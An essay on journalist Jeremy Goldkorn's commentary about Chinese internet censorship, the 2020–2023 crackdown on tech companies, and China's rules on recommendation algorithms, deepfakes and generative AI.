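# Jeremy Goldkorn on Chinese technology policy and AI regulation

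## Goldkorn's career and his writing on internet censorship

Jeremy Goldkorn is a South African-American editor who has spent most of his career explaining China to English-speaking readers. He founded Danwei, a website about Chinese media and the internet, co-founded the Sinica Podcast, and edited the US-based news company The China Project. His commentary on Chinese technology policy starts with the internet censorship of the 2000s, and he has been censored himself. He later covered the regulatory campaign against technology companies that began in 2020, China's rules on algorithms and AI, and the technology rivalry with the United States. He is more an editor and interviewer than a theorist, so his views are spread across yearbook chapters, newsletters, interviews and podcast conversations.

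Goldkorn moved from Johannesburg to China in 1995 and became managing editor of what ChinaFile, an online magazine on China, describes as Beijing's first independent English-language entertainment magazine. He edited and founded several other publications, and worked at Standards Group, a Beijing communications firm. In 2003 he started Danwei, a blog that translated Chinese-language articles and reported on the media and internet businesses. It later turned to research services, and the Financial Times bought it in 2013. In 2010 he and Kaiser Kuo, a musician and writer, founded Sinica, a weekly podcast on which the hosts discuss the news with guests. Goldkorn left China in 2015. That December the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations interviewed him in New York about China's internet culture and the founding of Danwei. The following year he became editor-in-chief of SupChina, later renamed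 The China Project, and he ran it until it closed in November 2023. By early 2024 he was an editorial fellow at ChinaFile.

### How the censorship worked

Chinese internet censorship in the Danwei years had two parts. One blocked foreign websites at the border. The other made companies inside China answer for what their users published. Goldkorn's fullest account of both is The China Story's *Behind The Great Firewall*, a chapter in the 2012 yearbook of the Australian Centre on China in the World. (The web version has no byline, but the contents list of The China Story (2012) gives him as the author.)

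The Great Firewall, a name Geremie Barmé and Sang Ye coined in *Wired* magazine in 1997, filters foreign sites. It works at fewer than ten gateways, which join China's networks to the rest of the internet. As Goldkorn described it, the software there can refuse requests for a web address or an IP address, the number that identifies a server. It can also interfere with the domain name system, the internet's directory, so that a user who asks for one site lands on another. And it can scan incoming pages and drop those with a high concentration of forbidden words. The filter could block individual pages within a site. Chinese users could open Amazon, for example, but not the pages that sold *The Party*, Richard McGregor's book about the Communist Party.

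People who wanted to get past the filter used a VPN (virtual private network), which encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a server abroad so that the gateway cannot read it. In 2011 Goldkorn noticed that many VPNs had become unreliable and guessed that engineers had upgraded the firewall. He doubted that the government would ever block VPNs completely, because banks and large companies needed them for secure traffic. In *The Crystal-Clear Waters of the Chinese Internet*, a chapter for the 2015 yearbook, Goldkorn and Lorand Laskai reported that the firewall's technicians spent several weeks of January 2015 throttling most VPN services until they barely worked.

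Controlling websites inside the country required less engineering. Anyone who ran a website on a Chinese server had to hold a licence, generally from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and several other state and Party bodies could tell the ministry to cut the site off. These bodies also told companies to delete stories, move them off the home page, or use only the version from Xinhua, the state news agency. They often gave these instructions by telephone to avoid a paper trail, and large web companies assigned staff to take the calls. When the instructions didn't cover something, owners had to guess whether it was allowed. Goldkorn called that uncertainty "part of the genius of the system", because a company that doesn't know exactly what is forbidden will avoid anything close to it, so officials seldom had to delete anything themselves.

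Censorship could produce absurd results. For his 2013 chapter, *China's Internet*, Goldkorn translated a long complaint by the journalist Wang Xiaofeng about "sensitive words", the terms that blog hosts programmed their software to reject. Wang gave the example of a sentence reporting that a television drama had drawn 6.4 percent of viewers. Many hosts would have refused it because "6.4" is shorthand for 4 June 1989, the date of the killings around Tiananmen Square. The hosts would not publish their lists, so writers could only find out which words were banned by trying to post them. In 2006, the American documentary series FRONTLINE put questions about censorship to Goldkorn and three other panelists. Goldkorn passed the questions to a Chinese blogger called Bingfeng, whose blog host at first would not let him post even the questions, according to FRONTLINE's *The Struggle to Control Information*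 (2006).

The same spring, the government launched a campaign under the slogan "Civilise Your Site, Be Civilised Online", and nineteen websites with blogging services signed a pact of self-discipline. Goldkorn wrote in 2013 that the campaign's slogans and management techniques had a lasting influence on how China ran the internet, and that its vocabulary was still in use even though the websites had changed a great deal.

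### The blocking of Danwei

China's firewall may have blocked Danwei itself as early as May 2007. Global Voices (2007) relayed unconfirmed reports of a block that month, though a reader in Dalian could still open the site.

Two years later Goldkorn sounded relaxed. In PBS News Hour's *China Appears to Tighten Internet Access Around Tiananmen Anniversary* (1 June 2009), he explained that his writers did not have to "cross many lines" because they commented on material that Chinese media had already published. He had picked the format partly so that Danwei could exist under the censorship system, a choice that reflected the caution he would later describe in Chinese companies.

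In June 2009, the Chinese government had ordered that new computers carry Green Dam, a filtering program which it presented as protection against pornography. On 24 June, Goldkorn found that he could not reach Google or Gmail. He wrote a letter to the "net nanny", the popular nickname for the censors, and Rebecca MacKinnon, a former CNN bureau chief in Beijing, quoted it the next day in CircleID's *China's Censorship Blowback* (2009). Goldkorn told the censors that they were making Chinese people "look like children on the world stage" and shaming the Communist Party.

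The block on Danwei followed on 3 July, according to China Herald's *Internet nanny tighter than ever* (2009), a post on the blog of a speakers' bureau that represented him. If that date is right, the ethnic riots in Xinjiang cannot have been the cause, because they broke out two days later. But Moss (2010), in an article also called *Behind The Great Firewall*, listed Danwei among the sites that censors blocked after the riots. Nothing beyond the timing connects the block to the letter, and the censors were closing many sites that year. Olesen (2009), in *Chinese Web sites close amid tightening controls*, traced the crackdown on social networking back to March, when Chinese users lost YouTube shortly after a video appeared there that purported to show security officials mistreating Tibetans. Two more social networking sites went offline on 21 July.

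Goldkorn worked out how the censors had blocked Danwei. He moved the site to a different server, and Chinese readers still could not open it. A block on the old server's IP address would not have affected the new server, so the censors must have blocked the domain name, danwei.org.

On 6 October 2009 the Guardian published an article by Goldkorn under the headline "So, Comrade, tell me: why did you censor my website?" The nearest thing to an answer in his later work is in the 2012 chapter, where he sorted the foreign sites behind the firewall into seven categories. He put Danwei with the blogs and niche sites that follow Chinese current events, next to China Digital Times, a project at the University of California, Berkeley. The other categories were critical news in Chinese, campaign groups and the banned Falun Gong movement, sensitive history, social media, pornography, and tools for getting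 round the firewall. His placement of Danwei suggests that the censors may have objected to the kind of site it was rather than to a particular article, but he did not claim to know. A month before Danwei was blocked, Isaac Mao, one of China's first bloggers, had complained to PBS News Hour that the government never wants to tell people why it blocks a site.

### "Chaos in the walled garden"

In 2011, at the University of Sydney, Goldkorn gave a talk called "Chaos in the walled garden: China's Great Firewall and thriving internet culture". In technology, a walled garden is a service whose owner decides what customers can reach. The title pairs heavy censorship with a lively internet, a combination he had been describing for years.

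In 2006 Goldkorn told FRONTLINE that anyone with a few dollars to spend in an internet café could reach the vast majority of the web, where an earlier generation had only state media and neighbourhood gossip. He defended the American internet companies in China because he thought they had widened people's access to information, even if they had made moral compromises. He expected China to become freer "by the year". He also thought that Westerners cared about free speech far more than most Chinese people did, and he was still saying so in 2009, when he met Moss in a Beijing park. To show how loose the controls on ordinary talk were, he shouted the name of Zhao Ziyang, the Party leader who lost his post after going out to the students in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The censors had banned Zhao's name as a search term, but nobody in the park stopped Goldkorn from shouting it.

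The best reply to this came in 2006 from a fellow panelist, Yan Sham-Shackleton, a Hong Kong blogger whose site China had banned. She accepted much of Goldkorn's description but did not think anyone could know what Chinese people wanted while the state jailed people for saying the wrong thing. She had recently shared a radio panel with Hao Wu, a filmmaker living in China, who was careful not to agree with her that the country needed free speech. A week later the authorities arrested him anyway. Goldkorn answered that he could not disagree with what the others had written, and that American audiences needed to hear more than one view of China. His answer was fair, but it did not rebut her point. What people say in public in such a country is weak evidence of what they want. Her objection does little to weaken his claim about how much they could now read and discuss.

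MacKinnon, who was also on the panel, argued that censorship on this scale would be impossible without the active compliance of private businesses, including foreign firms. Goldkorn's 2012 account of how domestic censorship worked supports her argument, but it does not quite refute his defence of the American firms, since a company can censor some of what its users read and still give them access to more than they had before.

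In January 2010, just after Google threatened to leave China rather than continue censoring its search results, the American radio programme On the Media asked Goldkorn whether the government would lose its legitimacy if the firewall came down. He didn't think so, and believed its fall would do "much less harm to the government than they think". He attributed the government's attachment to the firewall to a Leninist habit of control, and perhaps to something older in Chinese statecraft. He offered this as a hunch.

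A case in his 2012 chapter gives the hunch some support. On the evening of 23 July 2011, one high-speed train ran into another near Wenzhou. A student on board broke the news on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service, and users posted more than twenty million messages about the crash within a week. They shared video of what looked like a body falling from a carriage after officials had said all the dead were accounted for. Even the state broadcaster's best-known anchor criticised the railway ministry. On 29 July the propaganda authorities told media and internet companies to cut back their coverage, and by the next day the subject had vanished from Weibo's list of hot topics. (The chapter also puts the crash at the top of that list for over a month, which is impossible given these dates.) The official death toll stood at thirty-nine, while internet users compiled a list of forty-three.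 All of the important steps took place on Chinese sites, so the firewall had little to do with the outcome. The state allowed the story to spread for six days and then stopped it through the companies.

Later that year, Beijing residents had more success with online pressure. The US embassy had been publishing hourly readings on Twitter of PM2.5, the fine particles in smog that do most harm to health. The firewall blocked Twitter, but many iPhone owners in Beijing installed apps that carried the same readings. The property developer Pan Shiyi, who had more than eight million followers on Weibo, demanded that the government publish its own figures, and thousands of other residents joined him. In January 2012 Xinhua reported that Beijing would do so. Goldkorn called it "a rare victory for online people power". By contrast, in the spring of 2011 censors had removed every trace of the calls for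 "Jasmine" protests from the domestic internet. These cases suggest that online pressure could get the government to release information when the demand was narrow and nobody was organising against the Party. When people began to ask what had gone wrong with the system, as they did after Wenzhou, the government quickly restricted discussion. Still, Goldkorn judged 2011 a watershed, the year in which the internet became China's most important platform for public argument.

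By 2014 Goldkorn, who had once expected more freedom each year, was gloomier about politics and more impressed by the internet business. His chapter for that year's yearbook, *The Chinese Internet*, imagines a Mr Jin who falls asleep in Beijing in 1994 and wakes twenty years later to find that he can buy almost anything with his phone. Alibaba, the e-commerce company that Jack Ma founded, had just raised US$21.8 billion in New York. Goldkorn wrote that the internet was the only part of the economy in which state-owned firms had failed to win a significant share of the market. Meanwhile Xi Jinping had taken charge of a new Party group on internet security, and officials who used to be defensive about censorship now promoted "Internet sovereignty", the doctrine that each state may regulate its own part of the internet. Goldkorn saw that the doctrine helped deflect criticism, since outsiders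 have no standing to object if China is free to make its own rules. In his telling, the state's approach to regulating media, telecommunications and business had barely changed since 1994 and would have looked familiar to Mr Jin.

The censorship also did not seem to be doing China much commercial harm. Goldkorn and Laskai observed a year later that the government could dismiss the old criticism that its controls hampered innovation, since China had about 700 million people online and companies that rivaled Silicon Valley's. They also described a new agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which had been centralizing internet control since 2014. Goldkorn had ended his 2014 chapter by asking how Jack Ma's ambition to change the online world could coexist with Xi's preoccupation with security, but did not try to answer.

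### Whose words are whose

Much of the material published under Goldkorn's name is only partly his. The China Story's 2012 yearbook, *Red Rising, Red Eclipse*, contains his chapter as well as lists and data that the Centre compiled with Danwei Media under his direction. The lists show only what he thought worth collecting. He wrote the 2015 chapter with Laskai. Wang Xiaofeng wrote the protest against sensitive words, which Goldkorn chose to translate. Kaiser Kuo, Goldkorn's partner on Sinica, was speaking only for himself when he told Moss that he thought the Chinese government did eventually want civil rights for its people.

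The same care applies to SupChina and The China Project, which ran unsigned house articles alongside Goldkorn's own letters to subscribers. He expressed his own views in what he signed or said aloud. The house articles he published as editor are evidence of what he thought was worth publishing, and guests' claims are their own.

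## The crackdown on technology companies and the "Red New Deal"

The question Goldkorn had left open about Jack Ma and Xi Jinping became urgent on 3 November 2020, when Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments and lending affiliate of Ma's company Alibaba, days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised a record $37 billion. Zhai, Zhu and Leng reported in *How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth and took Ant's mega IPO* (2020) that Ma had told a summit in Shanghai on 24 October that regulation was stifling innovation and that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality.

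Over the next year the state moved against one industry after another. In April 2021 the State Administration for Market Regulation, the competition authority, fined Alibaba a record $2.8 billion for abusing its market dominance. In July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) suspended the ride-hailing company Didi's app two days after Didi listed its shares in New York. The same month the government barred tutoring companies from raising capital. In August another agency limited players under 18 to three hours of online games a week, between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays.

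Goldkorn and his colleagues at SupChina called all this the "Red New Deal". In his *Editor's note for Tuesday, September 7, 2021*, Goldkorn applied the phrase to Xi's crackdown on business, technology and culture, and to policies meant to weaken business titans, reduce inequality and head off challenges to the Party. *China's Red New Deal* (2021), an unsigned tracker SupChina published two days later, explained the name. "New Deal", borrowed from Franklin Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s, referred to the promise of less inequality and a better life for ordinary people. "Red" referred both to the measures' old-fashioned communist rationale and to the prospect that companies that got in the government's way would bleed.

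The list grew from 14 targets in the *Editor's note for Tuesday, August 31, 2021* to 19 in the tracker by 26 October. The total is a poor measure of how much the state was doing, because it counts Alibaba, which was fined, the same as virtual reality, where the only official move was a disapproving commentary in a state-owned newspaper.

Xi's own slogan was "common prosperity". In August 2021 he called for officials to "clean up and adjust excessively high income". In the *Editor's note for Tuesday, August 17, 2021*, Goldkorn thought this largely explained why China's billionaires were giving so much to charity. The tracker was long, but in December the political scientist Minxin Pei found that the Party had yet to work out specific, practical measures to carry out the slogan.

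Goldkorn set out his views most fully on the Sinica episode of 16 September 2021. He and Kaiser Kuo talked to Lizzi Lee, an economist turned journalist, and Jude Blanchette, a specialist in Chinese politics at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The transcript, The China Project's *Red New Deal or Raw New Deal?*, is useful because the guests disputed much of what the hosts assumed.

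### Control and social goods

Goldkorn asked listeners to keep in mind both that Xi was a ruthless leader who had neutered or crushed every threat to the Party's rule and would go on doing so, and that his government was also trying to achieve social goods: restraining the internet companies, getting gig workers a fair wage, making education less unequal and collecting taxes from billionaires. Goldkorn had made the same point in the *Editor's note for Wednesday, August 25, 2021*, writing that "Xi Jinping may be closing the Chinese mind" but was trying hard to keep the Chinese body well fed. That day had brought both guidelines for teaching Xi's thought from primary school to university and new rules to help Beijing's renters.

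The measures to help delivery workers support the second idea, since they are hard to explain as an attempt to crush a political threat. In September 2020, a Chinese exposé described the workers' conditions. Xi later promised to protect their interests, and regulators told food-delivery platforms to ensure that riders earned at least the local minimum wage. Six parcel companies announced they would raise their fees to pay couriers more.

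Goldkorn thought Western readers could understand the crackdown's aims by looking at their own technology companies. In the *Editor's note for Thursday, July 29, 2021*, he wrote that a benevolent dictator of the United States would consider destroying Facebook "and count it a social good", and would probably break up Amazon and Google or at least rein them in. The comparison works less well for procedure, because Amazon would have contested such a case. According to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*, the competition authority presented its objections to Alibaba on 6 April 2021 and announced the fine four days later, because the company had waived its right to comment, defend itself or ask for a hearing. Goldkorn acknowledged in the same note that Xi had made it clear that markets, laws and companies were there to serve the country, and only in ways that suited the Party.

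China passed the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021. On Sinica, Goldkorn described it as similar to the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, but much stronger, and expected the government to use it "for all its usual purposes, good and bad". That October he discussed data privacy on a podcast run by Orchid, a company with a privacy network to promote, whose blog quoted him in *SupChina's Jeremy Goldkorn on Data Privacy Laws and Political Control in China* (2021). He said many people in China felt that Alibaba and Tencent, the social media and gaming company, were abusing their power to profit from consumers, and that in theory the new rules would protect consumers' privacy. But the Party did not want companies to decide which data counted as sensitive. "The Party wants to be the one making those choices," he said, and he expected it to gather as much data as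 it could.

So the law could give shoppers some privacy from Alibaba but not from the state. The *Editor's note for Friday, August 20, 2021* had already cited a Wall Street Journal report in which policy analysts said the law was unlikely to limit state surveillance.

### Was it popular?

Goldkorn believed that many of the measures had popular support. When Kuo asked how people in China saw them, Goldkorn drew on what SupChina's colleagues there were hearing and on the anger on social media that its society columnist covered. People were angry with internet companies for exploiting their workers, and families were struggling with the cost and pressure of education. He said he could connect every crackdown to some popular complaint. He admitted that he described these policies differently from how a Chinese person would see them, and joked about venturing to speak for 1.4 billion people. He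 also noticed anxiety, because people did not know what was going on.

This is thin evidence for a claim about a whole country. Yan Sham-Shackleton's 2006 objection about judging opinion in a country that jails people for what they say still applied to social media in 2021. It applies less to complaints about private companies. Some of those complaints, like the exposé on delivery workers, came before the crackdown. They show that people were angry with the companies, but not that people liked what the government did next.

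Lee's example of tutoring suggests that approval could fade quickly. She said many parents and students welcomed the crackdown at first, as did her own parents, who were university professors in China and thought students arrived burnt out from school. Then families realised that they still had to compete for good schools. Nannies with physics doctorates appeared on the job market, and parents worried whether they were clever enough to find a tutor when everyone else was secretly doing the same.

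### The campaign style

Some commentators compared the events of 2021 to the Cultural Revolution, which Mao Zedong launched in 1966 against much of the Party's leadership. Goldkorn thought the comparison meaningless because, he said, people used the term for something bad that happened long ago and that they knew little about. But he thought a Party member from the 1950s would have recognised the method. A movement builds around certain language and slogans, and many state bodies take different actions at the same time, whether or not the leader of each department is directly in command. When Kuo brought up billionaires "voluntarily" giving up their profits, Goldkorn compared them to landlords handing over their property.

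Lee replied that Xi wanted to redirect the energies of entrepreneurs, whereas Mao's Party had eliminated entrepreneurs as a class. She is right about the difference in aims, but Goldkorn was talking about method, and she also saw a resemblance there, in the loose rhetoric and the fierce mass campaigns on single issues. His landlord example somewhat invited her objection, since the landlords of the 1950s were not allowed to stay in business.

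The four also discussed an essay by Li Guangman, a retired newspaper editor, whose handling by state media shows how loosely such a movement can run. Li had described the crackdowns as a "profound revolution", and many state media websites republished the essay. Hu Xijin, the nationalist editor of the *Global Times*, then criticised it, and several outlets took it down. Lee guessed that junior editors had misjudged the tone. Blanchette pointed out that the essay was still on the website of *Guangming Daily*, a central Party newspaper, while a reply by the market-friendly economist Zhang Weiying had disappeared. Goldkorn wondered whether Hu simply disliked seeing somebody else get the foreign media's attention. If Lee was right, the editors were guessing at what their superiors wanted, like the website owners in Goldkorn's 2012 account of censorship.

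The Chinese internet had been through campaigns before, too. When the Party called for "the construction of a civilized internet" that September, the *Editor's note for Tuesday, September 14, 2021* said that the first such campaign was in 2006. This precedent supports Goldkorn's view that the Party was using an old method, but it also means the method cannot explain why so much happened in 2021.

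### Were the measures connected?

Goldkorn and Kuo had based the episode on the idea that the measures were connected, but Goldkorn conceded that Lee had undercut that premise. Lee thought any common denominator would be as vague as "control". She thought the timing had a simpler explanation. The government had put growth first during the pandemic and postponed regulations that might slow it, so by 2021 it had a backlog.

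Blanchette put more weight on the political calendar. He cited the economist Barry Naughton's observation that big shifts in Chinese policy often come about a year before a Party Congress, and the next one was due in 2022. He doubted that Xi had a master plan. He thought Xi knew his general direction, but that the plan probably got hazy after three or four years. Some of the measures also looked too clumsy to be part of a careful plan, with the CAC and the competition authority moving faster than the industry ministry.

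Goldkorn defended the connection by citing *Xi Jinping's Pivot to the State*, a speech that former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd had given at the Asia Society that week. Rudd had argued that a "red thread" ran through the announcements. Goldkorn summarized the thread as a turn away from the private sector and toward the state. Lee wanted evidence and a testable hypothesis. Blanchette answered that these trends had dominated since 2015 or 2016, so they could not explain what was different now.

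Goldkorn found a better argument in Lee's own remarks. She thought that Xi's 2013 reform blueprint already contained most of the economic programme of 2021, including a larger role for the Party in private business. Goldkorn suggested that, in that case, the crackdowns all came from a strategic way of thinking that Xi had announced from the start. Lee agreed that Xi's philosophy had been consistent, though his priorities had changed. Their positions were therefore fairly close. Many agencies trying to please the same leader can produce related measures without anyone planning them together, and Goldkorn's description of a campaign allows for this.

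One prediction provides a modest test of whether the crackdown followed a pattern. On 2 August 2021 SupChina's guide to the crackdown advised readers to look out for concentrated industries that the public already disliked and that mattered little to the state's priorities. It named gaming, advertising, healthcare and real estate. Gaming shares plunged the next day, as the *Editor's note for Tuesday, August 3, 2021* noted. By October the tracker listed gaming and real estate but had no separate entries for advertising or healthcare. The two correct predictions were easier to make because the state had been restricting gaming since 2018 and developers' borrowing since 2020. Blanchette remarked of investors that anyone who had really foreseen the crackdowns would have made enough money betting against the shares to retire, and that applies to this prediction too.

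Ant's case supports both sides. Lee treated it as an effort to restore financial control, which fits the regulators' later demands that Ant restructure as a financial holding company and spin off its consumer credit data. But financial regulators had been worried for a long time, and their worries do not explain why the state waited until the last few days before the listing. Four regulators called in Ma and two Ant executives on the night of 2 November, and the suspension came the next day. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had made the decision personally after Ma infuriated government leaders. Goldkorn wrote in the *Editor's note for Thursday, November 12, 2020* that the affair "reeks of politics", while accepting that Ant had behaved like a bank without being willing to follow banking rules. His version accounts for more of the evidence because it can explain both the timing and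 the regulators' demands.

Didi is harder to classify. In the *Editor's note for Monday, July 12, 2021*, Goldkorn concluded that the affair was "part of an intentional clawback of financial and jurisdictional power by Beijing" rather than merely a failure of coordination among regulators. Lee gave a more complicated account on Sinica. She said the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security had fought for years over who controlled cybersecurity reviews, and the new Data Security Law was not yet in force. She understood from media reports and people directly connected with Didi that the CAC had proposed a self-review, which the company took to be optional but the regulator meant as a condition of listing.

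Later events support her account of how the affair began. China introduced compulsory security reviews for technology companies listing abroad only after Didi listed, according to Lawfare, and Didi indicated that it did not know a crackdown was coming. But DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses* (2022) cited reports that the company had ignored government warnings to delay the listing.

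The CAC investigated Didi for a year and then fined it 8 billion yuan. The state could have settled a mere misunderstanding in weeks. Vincent Brussee, in *Didi fine marks new phase in Beijing's rectification of tech sector*, put the fine at over four per cent of the company's annual revenue and thought the real motive was national security. Goldkorn seems to have been right about where policy was going, even if the first steps were as confused as Lee described.

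### The guests change their minds

Lee and Blanchette returned to Sinica on 10 November 2021. The China Project's *An economy reforged* (2021), the transcript published that December, shows both moving toward the hosts' view. Lee said she had missed the larger pattern, especially on social issues. She had attributed the restrictions on gaming and fan clubs to Xi's personal morality. Then the Party journal *Qiushi* published his August speech, which linked common prosperity to hard work and criticised "lying flat", the popular idea of opting out of the rat race. The speech led her to connect the social measures to the economic ones.

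Blanchette now thought that "Red New Deal" understated the change, which he expected to be as profound as the one in 1992, when Deng Xiaoping revived market reform. He still did not consider Didi part of it.

Xi himself had presented the measures as a package, which helped persuade them. But a leader can do that after the fact, and a speech that ties a dozen policies to one slogan is weak evidence that they had a common origin. Blanchette was also persuaded because Beijing was now matching its rhetoric with action, above all in its willingness to let property developers suffer. Even so, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University later identified six separate goals of the campaign against online platforms in *The Great Rectification*, including reducing financial risk, controlling content and supporting technology development. Lee's original advice to consider the measures individually still holds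 up well.

Goldkorn had less to revise and mostly asked questions. One of his better questions was how local governments, which depended on land sales, would pay their bills if Beijing brought down the property market. He had not softened his view of the Party's methods. When Blanchette summarised its message to the public as a promise to listen, Goldkorn added what he saw as the rest: "we will ruthlessly crush you and grind up your bones."

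### How the crackdown ended

Beijing tried to reassure businesses during the crackdown. On 8 September 2021, the *People's Daily* promised continued support for private companies on its front page. Goldkorn commented in the *Editor's note for Wednesday, September 8, 2021* that the asset manager BlackRock would "lap it up" and that George Soros perhaps would not.

By January 2023 Didi was accepting new users again, and a senior bank regulator had said that the "rectification" of at least some platforms was "basically complete", according to DigiChina (2023). That July, regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million), and investors hoped this would end the crackdown. Premier Li Qiang met executives from nearly a dozen internet companies and praised their contribution to demand, innovation and employment. Goldkorn called this "quite a change of tune" in the *Editor's note for July 13,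 2023* and took it as a sign of how worried the government was about the economy. A week later, after the Party leadership and the cabinet issued a plan to support private business, he wrote in the *Editor's note for July 20, 2023* that Beijing had "effectively declared an end" to the crackdown. He compared the reversal to the way Beijing had suddenly abandoned its zero-COVID policy.

A government with a firm long-term plan would not have needed to reverse course so sharply, which supports Blanchette's picture of a leader with a general direction but only a vague plan. But the state kept much of the control it had gained. MERICS, a Berlin think tank, reported that in January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant and the state took a one per cent stake in an Alibaba subsidiary, with a board seat and some power to review content. Goldkorn had said on Sinica in 2021 that such token stakes were a sign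 of the control the government wanted over social media companies.

He had also written in July 2021 that entrepreneurship was not dead, and that Chinese semiconductor and hardware companies would probably benefit while social media and e-commerce struggled. Three years later, The Wire China described huge recent investments in AI and other areas, and presented both the crackdown and the spending as part of a long pattern of shifts in Beijing's approach to technology.

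## Rules on algorithms and generative AI

SupChina's list of crackdowns included one on companies that relied heavily on algorithms. The rules for that crackdown were the first of three sets that the CAC, China's internet regulator, produced in under two years. The first set covered algorithms that recommend content, the second covered deepfakes, and the third covered chatbots like ChatGPT. Few comments by Goldkorn on these rules have turned up, and he gave a clear opinion only on the first set.

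The CAC published its draft on recommendation algorithms on 27 August 2021. In his *Editor's note for Friday, August 27, 2021*, Goldkorn saw an obvious political concern in the draft, writing that "Like people, algorithms must be censored." But he found many of the rules "very sensible" and thought they would also make sense for Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Amazon. He quoted Kendra Schaefer, who covers technology at the consultancy Trivium and thought China had now gone beyond the European Union. He also quoted Rogier Creemers, who called China a leader in regulating many of these fields and pointed out that a democracy could have required political balance on YouTube, as many democracies require of broadcasters.

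SupChina's unsigned tracker soon gave a similar reading, finding both old-fashioned censorship in the rules and complaints that Western critics also made about their own technology companies. The tracker only noted the resemblance, whereas Goldkorn approved of much of the draft.

### The algorithm rules

The final version took effect on 1 March 2022. It covers search results, rankings, the software that picks a user's next video, and the systems that assign work to drivers and couriers.

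The censorship is easy to find in the final text. In Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Translation* (2022), platforms must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", official phrases for content the Party approves of. They must display such content prominently on home pages, in pop-ups and in lists of popular searches. The final version also lists promoting socialist core values as a purpose. The opening of the August draft, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), didn't mention those values, but adding them probably changed little, since the draft already required platforms to spread positive energy.

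Article 14 forbids companies to manipulate search rankings or lists of popular topics to influence public opinion. Article 11 requires them to intervene in the same lists to promote mainstream values. Together, the articles make companies steer opinion for the state while barring them from doing so for their own ends. That October, Goldkorn said that the Party itself wanted to make the choices about personal data, and his point also applies to these rules.

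The protection for couriers is vaguer than its admirers suggested. Article 20 requires platforms to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay and working time. Schaefer later gave the example of a courier who finishes a delivery in 15 minutes by running red lights, after which the algorithm allows the next courier only 15 minutes. Article 20 sets no minimum delivery time and no limit on hours, so a platform could comply on paper without fixing this. Article 21, on price discrimination, is similarly vague. It bars companies from using customers' habits to charge them "unreasonably" different prices, but does not define "unreasonably".

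The rules gave users firmer rights over what they see, letting them switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that a company uses to profile them. A company that denies them these rights and refuses to correct the problem faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a firm like Tencent. Other laws govern breaches of the clauses on values, couriers and prices.

Schaefer discussed those other laws with Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale, in April 2023 on *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, a Sinica episode that Kaiser Kuo hosted without Goldkorn. (The "Jeremy" in the transcript is Daum.) Daum said that Chinese laws for new industries are often aspirational, but that the state regulated speech long before the internet and that breaking those rules has "very real consequences". A platform that neglects positive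 energy may therefore face worse consequences than one that overworks its couriers, even though the algorithm rules treat the two offences the same way.

Schaefer thought Western readers were too quick to dismiss the consumer protections as fake. In her account, European privacy law protects people's data from both companies and the government, while in China the government helps users keep their data from companies and has strong reason to enforce that kind of privacy. Goldkorn had said something similar about the data protection law. This explains how the same document can contain both sincere consumer protection and censorship.

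In the final version, regulators also added clauses on fraud against elderly users and on monopolies, but removed the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". Goldkorn had approved of the draft, so his approval may not extend to these changes.

### Where the mixture came from

The two halves of the algorithm rules have different origins, according to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Sheehan traced the term "algorithmic recommendation" to a 2017 state media campaign against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The Party objected that algorithms were deciding what people read, which it considered its own job. In April 2018, Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, over inappropriate content. The company blamed algorithms that recommended videos by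 popularity and users' tastes without judging their quality or truth, as Zhang recounts in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" through which such a concern passes before it becomes a rule. Party ideology and foreign debates influence it, scholars and companies argue over it, and finally the bureaucracy writes it down. Other people can add their own concerns along the way. Academics and journalists who had documented delivery workers' conditions brought about the courier clause, and the crackdown on technology companies led to the clauses on competition and pricing.

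If Sheehan is right, control came first and the parts that Goldkorn found sensible were added later. The CAC may still have been sincere about those parts, but the order suggests that it would put control first if the two conflicted.

The second set of rules, on "deep synthesis", took effect on 10 January 2023 and covers text, images, sound and video that algorithms generate or alter. Tencent, one of the companies the rules bind, had popularised the term as a bland substitute for "deepfakes". Providers must conspicuously label content that might mislead the public, register users under their real names, and prompt users to get consent from people whose personal information they edit. The content must also "adhere to the correct political direction". On Sinica, Schaefer recalled that people in China, as elsewhere, were worried about disinformation and revenge pornography, and she imagined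 a fake video of Xi Jinping singing the American national anthem.

Regulators finalised these rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The chatbot draft

The deep synthesis rules already applied to chatbots, but their drafters had been thinking mainly of fake video and sound. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a new draft, on generative AI, with stricter requirements for text and training data. Goldkorn summarised it in the *Editor's note for April 11, 2023* without giving a verdict. He explained that chatbots must not produce content that subverts the state, and that companies would be responsible for illegal output and for problems in their training data.

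He added that he had talked to the American radio show The World about the rules that day. The episode, *China to rein in AI chat* (2023), came out on the same date. The programme's summary of the segment, *China reining in AI chat, too*, describes China as "clamping down" on its AI companies for fear of losing state control, but it does not name or quote Goldkorn, so it isn't evidence of his opinion. A month later, in the *Editor's note for May 12, 2023*, he described China's first arrest for a crime involving ChatGPT as "a glimpse, perhaps, into our coming brave new world", a quip that doesn't state a position on regulation.

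On Sinica, Schaefer thought the draft had thrown "a big wrench" into Chinese companies' ability to train large models. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who was then on OpenAI's board, also expected developers to struggle to assemble enough training data. They would have to guarantee that the data was accurate, objective and diverse, and that it contained nothing that infringed intellectual property. Kimball Chen, a student editor, objected to the requirement that a chatbot's output be "true and accurate", because a language model learns patterns in text and has no built-in way to distinguish true statements from false ones.

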